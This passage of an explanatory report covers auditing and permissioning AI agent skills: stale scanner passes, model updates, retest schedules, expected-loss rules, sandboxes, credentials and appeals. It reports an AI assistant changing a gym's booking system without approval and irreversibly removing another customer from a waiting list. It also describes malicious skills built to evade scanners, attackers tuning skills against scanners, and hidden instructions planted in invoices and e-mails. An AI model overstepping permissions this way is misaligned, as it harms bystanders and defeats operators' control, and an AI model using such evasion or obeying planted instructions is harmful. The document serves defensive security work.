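| Attackers' knowledge | Nothing in the system differs, so the auditor has to send a notice | A test with the new attack, or a scan with the updated scanner |

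A skill and the agent's configuration often change together. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) followed 3,159 skills and found that updates to a skill also changed the agent's configuration more often than other updates of similar size did. Moving an agent to different software can also affect whether a pass stays valid. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code enforces a skill's list of allowed tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not.

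A malicious skill that an old scanner passed may fail an improved one, but a gate that reuses stored verdicts will still let it through. According to The Hacker News, the firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh three weeks before AIR published its demonstration. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that approved skills may become risky as attacks evolve, and they leave regular re-auditing to whoever governs the system.

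### An agent whose model changes after a month

Suppose an agent that answers customers' email passes an audit on 1 March, and the model's provider updates the model on 1 April. None of the company's own files change, so a gate that compares only file hashes keeps admitting the agent. A gate that also checks the model's version number detects the update, unless the provider has released the new model under the old name. Buyers should therefore ask for fixed, dated versions.

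The 300 failures are evidence about the old agent. Say that its attack success rate was 0.3%, and that one update in ten weakens such an agent so badly that the rate rises to 10%. On 1 April the expected rate is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.27%,

about four times what it was the day before. If attackers send 100 hostile e-mails before the retest, the company should expect about 1.3 successes instead of 0.3.

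A short retest can detect a change this large. Thirty attacks would all fail 91% of the time if the success rate were still 0.3%, but only 4% of the time if it had risen to 10%. Thirty failed attacks therefore reduce the chance that the update weakened the agent from 10% to about 0.5%. A smaller change is much harder to detect. If a bad update raises the success rate only to 1%, thirty failed attacks reduce the chance of a bad update from 10% to 8%, and 300 reduce it to 1.3%.

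The retest can start by repeating the March attacks, which takes little work, and one success would be enough to withdraw the pass. The retest also needs adaptive attacks. Until it is finished, the company can keep using the old model, if the provider still offers it, or restrict what the agent may do.

### Annual, quarterly and continuous testing

Triggers work only for changes that somebody notices. Suppose that unnoticed changes serious enough to invalidate a pass happen at random λ times a year, and that each retest catches whatever has changed. With *T* years between tests, the share of the time during which a gate relies on an outdated pass is

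1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

| Time between tests | Share of time on an outdated pass, at two such changes a year |
|---|---|
| A year | 57% |
| Three months | 21% |
| A month | 8% |
| A week | 2% |

In this example, the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires are a large improvement on annual ones. Testing even more often is worthwhile if the tests are cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues estimate that comparing a skill with its surrounding project costs about one cent, and they consider weekly scans affordable for a marketplace. A full scan of the 32,896 skills listed on SkillsDirectory would cost about $320. Attack tests by skilled people cost far more.

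In December 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, proposed continuous independent assurance for security products. Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, argues that AI agents reduce the skill and effort an attack requires and leave defenders less time to respond. He recommends adaptive tests with repeatable evidence, and says researchers still have to establish what works and what it costs to sustain. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose a framework for continuous assurance of AI agents.

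Cisco has a stake in how such tests work. In Cisco Talos' *Ryan Liles, master of technical diplomacy*, Liles says his main job is getting outsiders to test Cisco's products, because "no one's going to take our word for it". His argument for independent tests is sound, but a large vendor can afford ongoing testing more easily than a small competitor can. Someone other than the vendors should therefore choose the tests and the rule for passing.

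That rule needs care when tests run every day. Suppose an agent's true attack success rate is 0.1%, the auditor makes 300 attempts a day, and one successful attack means a fail. The agent has a 26% chance of failing each day and an 88% chance of failing at least once in a week, even though it hasn't become weaker. The auditor should instead judge the accumulated results for each version of the agent. But those results lose much of their value whenever the agent changes. If the model or its instructions change every month, a team that makes 100 attempts a day collects only about 3,000 on each version, too few to support a claim that the success rate is below 0.1%.

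## Setting the rule: what a pass may unlock

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits argued that nobody should leave the choice of skills to a scanner. Its testers wrote four malicious skills that, between them, got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of the four took less than an hour to devise and build. The firm advises organisations to keep agents that do sensitive work away from public marketplaces, use curated collections instead (it recommends its own, among others), pin skills to exact versions, and control who may add or update them.

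The case for automation is that there are too many skills for people to review. ClawHub held 65,175 listings in June 2026, nearly twice as many as 91 days earlier, and Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of them had neither a star nor a comment. A star doesn't prove that anyone read the skill, so the share without any outside review may be higher. At $50 a review, reviewing every listing once would cost about $3.3 million, and keeping up with that spring's growth would have cost about $17,000 a day.

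### Testing both arguments

Trail of Bits showed that an attacker who can check a skill against the scanner before publishing it will probably get through. Its four skills can't show how many malicious publishers take that trouble. In the test described earlier, Cisco's default scanner passed 8.75% of malicious skills and 45% of harmless ones, which lowered a 5% chance of malice to 1.0%. Suppose that one malicious publisher in ten revises a skill until it passes. The share of malicious skills that pass is then

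0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 8.75% = 17.9%,

and the chance that a passed skill is malicious doubles to 2.0%. If four in ten do so, malicious skills pass about as often as harmless ones, and a pass is worth nothing. Much of the malware found on ClawHub consisted of near-copies from a single campaign, so a scanner can still remove a lot of it. But the more gates rely on a scanner, the more reason attackers have to test against it first.

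The argument from scale is strong for a marketplace but weak for most of its users, since a company that needs 40 skills can have all of them reviewed for $2,000. Even a marketplace could limit reviews to its most popular skills. The top tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, and reviewing them would cost about $326,000. However, the remaining skills account for more than half of downloads, and attackers could concentrate on them.

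Both arguments also depend on how well people review. Xiong and Zhang judged the scanners against their reviewers' agreed labels, so their study gives no error rate for the reviewers. A user who clicks "approve" has less time than those reviewers and usually less expertise. In an invented example, a ten-second approval costs 25 cents and catches 5% of malicious skills, while a proper review costs $50 and catches 80%. The click is worth its cost once the expected loss without any review exceeds $5, but it leaves 95% of the risk in place, so a company that counts such clicks as reviews will think it is much safer than it is.

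### When accepting costs less than reviewing

Let *p* be the chance that a passed item is bad, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a review that would certainly catch it. Accepting the item without a review costs *p* × *L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c*. Automatic acceptance is therefore cheaper only when

*p* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *L* < *c*/*p*.

With a $50 review and a pass from Cisco's scanner, *p* is 1.0% (1.013% before rounding), so the gate may accept a possible loss of up to about $4,900. After a pass from OSS-Detect-Backdoor, *p* is 4.7% and the limit is about $1,060, only about $60 more than the $1,000 limit with no scan.

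The limit varies much more with how common malicious skills are. The table uses Cisco's scanner and a $50 review throughout.

| Chance of malice before the scan | Chance after a pass | Largest loss to accept without review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.03% | $160,000 |
| 1.9% | 0.4% | $13,300 |
| 5% | 1.0% | $4,900 |
| 12% | 2.6% | $1,900 |

Someone who finds all four rows equally plausible should average the chances after a pass, because the expected loss rises in proportion to *p*. The average is 1.0%, which gives a limit of about $5,000. Averaging the four limits instead would give about $45,000, nine times too high.

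Real reviews miss things. If a review catches only a share *r* of the bad items that passed the scan, reviewing costs *c* plus the loss from those it misses, (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. Automatic acceptance is then cheaper when

*r* × *p* × *L* < *c*.

With *r* = 60%, the limit for automatic acceptance rises from $4,900 to about $8,200. It rises because a less effective review needs a larger possible loss to justify its cost, not because the items are safer. At a possible loss of $100,000, acceptance costs $1,013 on average and review costs $455, so review is better but still leaves a large risk. *r* also has to be estimated from bad items that the scanner missed, which are probably harder for a person to catch than bad items in general.

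The formula leaves out the option of refusing the item, which is often the best choice. If a skill would save its user $20 but has an expected loss of $100, the user should refuse it without spending $50 on a review.

For an agent that faces attacks from outside, the company has to replace *p* with the expected number of successful attacks while the permission lasts. If an agent has a 0.3% attack success rate and receives 100 hostile e-mails a month, about 0.3 attacks a month will succeed. If each successful attack costs $500, the expected loss is $150 a month, which the company can compare with the cost of having a person approve the agent's actions.

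### Losses that strike many users at once

A marketplace that approves a skill for *N* users should compare *c* with *p* × *N* × *L*. With 1,000 users and a pass from Cisco's scanner, a $50 review is worthwhile once each user stands to lose about $5. A marketplace should therefore review many skills that no single user would pay to have reviewed. The same calculation supports Trail of Bits' advice on curated collections, because members split the cost of each review, although a reviewer's mistake can then affect all of them.

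The average loss doesn't show how bad the worst case can be. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, a skill that passed the audit has a 1% chance of being malicious, and a malicious skill costs $5,000 for each agent that installs it. If every agent installs a different skill and the skills are independent, the company should expect about ten malicious skills and a loss of $50,000, and it will rarely lose more than $100,000. If all the agents install the same skill, the expected loss is still $50,000, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $5 million. A company that couldn't survive that loss needs to limit its total possible loss as well as its average loss.

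Installing the skill in stages reduces both. Suppose ten agents try it for a week, and harm from a malicious skill has a 70% chance of becoming visible in that time. The other 990 agents then install a malicious skill only 30% of the time, which cuts the expected loss from $50,000 to about $15,400. This precaution would fail against a malicious skill that does no harm in its first week.

Governments give similar advice for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, recommends starting with little access and autonomy and expanding them as evaluation continues. Evaluation results should also determine when to remove access.

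### Limiting the loss

Suppose a passed skill could reach payment credentials and cost its user $500,000. With *p* at 1.0%, the expected loss is about $5,100. A scanner twice as good would halve it. If the user instead gives the agent a prepaid card with $200 on it and keeps the other credentials out of reach, the expected loss falls to $2. Scanning alone would achieve that only if it brought *p* down to about one in 250,000.

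A limit on the loss also works when the estimate of *p* is wrong, which is likely given how much the estimates differ. The joint guidance favours this approach, advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that agents should always run in a robust sandbox that controls what they can communicate with.

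A sandbox can fail, and the NCSC warned that an agent may find weaknesses in it. Suppose the files inside are worth $100, the same machine holds credentials worth $500,000, and a malicious skill escapes in one case out of a hundred. The average loss from a malicious skill is then 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,099, nearly all of it from the escapes. Moving the credentials to a machine the agent can't reach cuts the average to about $100, so removing what an attacker wants can reduce losses more than strengthening the sandbox.

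When an agent does need credentials, the NCSC recommends giving each agent a separate identity and short-lived credentials. The joint guidance suggests that the credentials expire when the job is done. If a company takes 30 days to notice a theft, a key that expires after an hour gives the thief an hour to use it instead of 30 days. An automated attack may need only seconds, though, so the key should also allow as few actions as possible.

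Network access should be off by default, with a list of permitted destinations. This stops a skill from sending files to an unlisted server or fetching new instructions from a page like the one AIR rewrote. It gives less protection if a permitted site lets anyone post, because a skill could publish stolen data there. The NCSC therefore also mentions service-aware proxies. Such a proxy could let an agent read from a code-hosting site but not post to it.

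A spending cap limits the loss per period, so the total loss depends on how soon someone notices. A cap of $100 a day allows a loss of $3,100 if the company checks its account only at the end of a 31-day month.

Reversible actions do less harm when they go wrong, but it's easy to misjudge which actions are reversible. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. This harmed someone who had never agreed to use the agent, so an estimate of *L* should include harm to other people. Data disclosure is also irreversible, even with a backup.

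Someone must also be able to stop the agent at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. But stopping the agent limits only later harm. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### Five levels of permission

These controls make it possible to match each permission to the evidence it needs. The levels and amounts in the table below are illustrative, and "pass" means a current pass for the exact files. The amounts at the first four levels are below the $4,900 limit.

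| Permission | Assumed largest loss | Evidence needed beyond a pass | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public or dummy files in a sandbox with no network | $10 | None | The gate |
| Edit copies of ordinary files, with no network | $500 | A successful test of restoring the originals; only file types that the scanner can read | The gate |
| Reach named sites with credentials that last an hour | $2,000 | Hashes of everything the skill loads; a test that other sites are blocked | The gate |
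| Send messages or spend money up to a cap | $4,000 | Adaptive attack tests on this agent with these tools; tests of the cap and the stop button | The gate up to the cap, a person above it |
| Use production credentials | $500,000 | All of the above, and a full review by a named person | A person, for each action with a large or irreversible effect |

The joint guidance would not support the last row, because it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An organisation that goes further should at least follow the guidance's advice that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

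The NCSC distinguishes between having a human in, on or out of the loop. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes a range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act entirely alone. An agent that relies on a person to carry out its suggestions belongs near the top of the table, provided the person checks them.

The row depends on what the agent can do, because a skill runs with the agent's permissions. A text-formatting skill installed on an agent with production credentials belongs in the last row. The company can treat it as low-risk only if it runs on a separate agent without those credentials. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read private documents and access the network can leak those documents, while either permission alone leaks little or nothing.

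A gate can't rely on skills to declare what they need. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's listings for signs of twelve powerful abilities, such as running commands or using credentials, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. Only 450 of their 153,986 matches came from a formal declaration. The rest came from crude text patterns, which can count a web address as a sign of network access. The gate should therefore impose the permissions itself and let a skill fail if it needs more.

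For moderate-stakes decisions, the joint guidance suggests approval by several agents, which should run on different models if their votes are to count separately. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests that a person also approve.

Estimating the largest loss is hard too. In September 2026 the NCSC published a framework for rating how risky an automated defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the safest actions are often tasks that advise a person without changing a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC said more research is needed on how to prove that actions rated "low risk" really are. Until that research is done, a company should base *L* on what the agent is able to do, even if it usually does much less.

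### A skill that handles invoices

For example, suppose a skill from an unknown publisher reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments, and has passed Cisco's default scanner (all the amounts here are invented). The company's finance agent can log in to the bank, where a malicious skill could steal $200,000. The expected loss is about $2,030, some forty times the price of a review, so the gate should not admit the skill to that agent. A review that catches 80% of malicious skills would bring the total cost down to about $455, which is still more than a year's savings if the skill saves the company $300 a year.

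The company therefore installs the skill on a separate agent that sees only copies of the invoices and has no network or bank access. This agent writes a list of draft payments for a clerk to approve. A malicious skill could still put a thief's account number in the list, so an ordinary program compares every number with the company's register of suppliers and rejects any that don't match. The company estimates that a malicious skill would now cost it $1,000. The expected loss is now $10, which is less than the cost of a review, so the gate may accept the skill.

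A few months later the company wants the agent to pay invoices under $200 without a clerk. Now outsiders matter as well as the skill's author, because anyone can send an invoice with hidden instructions. An auditor has made 300 attacks on this configuration without success, and an observer who began with no opinion would expect a success rate of about 0.33%. With 100 hostile invoices a month, the expected loss is

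100 × 0.33% × $200 = $66 a month.

Having a clerk approve 400 payments a month costs $400, at a dollar per approval. If attacks succeed 0.33% of the time, automatic payment costs less, even if the clerk would catch every fraud. But the 0.33% covers only the attacks the auditor tried. If attackers switch to an untested category with a 10% success rate, the company loses $2,000 a month.

The company can solve this with a rule outside the model, but not with more tests of the same kind. The rule is that the bank connection accepts only account numbers already in the register, which the agent can't change. At worst, a planted instruction could then make the agent pay a genuine supplier too much or twice. If recovering each mistaken payment takes $20 of staff time, ten mistakes a month cost $200, which is still less than the clerk costs. A dishonest supplier might refuse to return the money, so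 the company also sets a daily cap and checks the payments every evening.

When the skill is updated, its hash changes and the agent goes back to drafting payments until the new version passes an audit. The agent also goes back to drafting when its underlying model changes, until someone repeats the attack tests.

### Expired and missing verdicts

Some software checks a permission only at start-up and then reuses the answer. The joint guidance calls the result a stale "allow" decision. In its example, a company gives a scheduling component broad access when a customer-support agent starts. An attacker later takes over the component, and the agent keeps using its old authorisation to reach account functions. The guidance recommends checking authorisation for each request at one central point. That point could also check that the audit pass is still valid.

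The gate must not treat a missing verdict as a pass. Without a verdict, *p* stays at its value before the scan. At 5%, a $50 review is worthwhile for any possible loss above $1,000, so the gate can still admit a skill to the first two levels in the table. Of the 65,175 listings that Xiong and Zhang studied, 3,185 (4.9%) lacked a usable result from at least one of ClawHub's three scanners.

Missing information may be a warning sign. File records were missing for 5.12% of the listings that disappeared from ClawHub by July, but for only 0.38% of those that remained. Publishers withdraw skills for many reasons, so the listings that disappeared were not necessarily malicious, but the difference is a reason not to assume that items without a verdict resemble the rest.

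During a scanner outage, the gate has to weigh the cost of waiting against the extra risk of admitting skills unscanned. Suppose 20 people each want to install a skill that could lose them $1,000, and a delay costs each person $5. Waiting would cost $100 in total. Admitting all 20 skills unscanned would cost $1,000 on average, compared with about $200 if the scanner had worked and passed them, so the gate should wait. If the skills run in a sandbox that limits each possible loss to $10, admitting all 20 would cost $10 on average, so the gate can let them in there.

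Skills already in use can keep running until their passes expire, and should then drop to a lower permission level. The joint guidance calls this kind of partial service "graceful degradation" and advises that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

### False alarms and appeals

Legitimate skills sometimes have to do things that look suspicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for Office documents include a helper script that loads outside code in a way malware might, most likely to work around a restriction where Anthropic runs them. One part of Cisco's scanner rated this a medium risk, but the scanner's language model rated it low based on the explanation in the skill's own text. A malicious author could write an equally good explanation, so a person reviewing an appeal should run the skill to check the claim.

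A fail isn't strong evidence of malice either. In the earlier marketplace of 10,000 skills, only 8% of the skills that Cisco's default scanner refused were malicious. If a malicious skill can do $10 of damage in the read-only sandbox, running a flagged skill there carries an expected loss of 80 cents. The gate could allow that while the publisher appeals, unless the scan matched known malware.

If one publisher in ten appealed, the roughly 5,200 harmless skills refused in that marketplace would need about 520 reviews, at a cost of $26,000. Malicious publishers would appeal too, and if they did so at the same rate, a reviewer who approved every appeal would be right 92% of the time. The marketplace should therefore slip known malicious skills into the queue to measure how many each reviewer catches.

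A successful appeal should exempt only one finding in one version of the skill. Exempting the publisher would also exempt any later malicious update. The exemption should also specify the environment, since a workaround that an agent needs in one environment may have no legitimate use in another.

### Logs and the signs of a bad rule

For every decision, the gate should record the hash of the files, the verdict and its date, the versions of the scanner and the rule, the permission granted, and the name of anyone who overrode the result. The joint guidance says that agents should have no write access to logs, and that deleting a log should require a person's approval. It also says that full logs of an agent's activity are large and repetitive. The gate's decision records are small, so a company can store them separately and keep them longer.

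These records can show when a rule has stopped working. If people override most refusals, the scanner probably raises too many false alarms, or users have learned to ignore it. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, the company should lower its estimate of *r*. Permissions that only increase are another warning sign. In one example from the joint guidance, a company evaluates a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

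A company can also test the gate by submitting 20 known malicious skills through a private channel every quarter. At the 8.75% miss rate from the earlier test, about two should pass, and six or more would pass less than 1% of the time. Six or more passes would therefore mean the scanner has become worse or these skills are harder to detect than those in the original test. The company should then reduce the permissions that a pass unlocks until it knows why.

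The rule may also fail because employees bypass it. If a search of the company's machines finds skills that never went through the gate, employees may have found the gate too slow or too strict, and its records will make the company look safer than it is.
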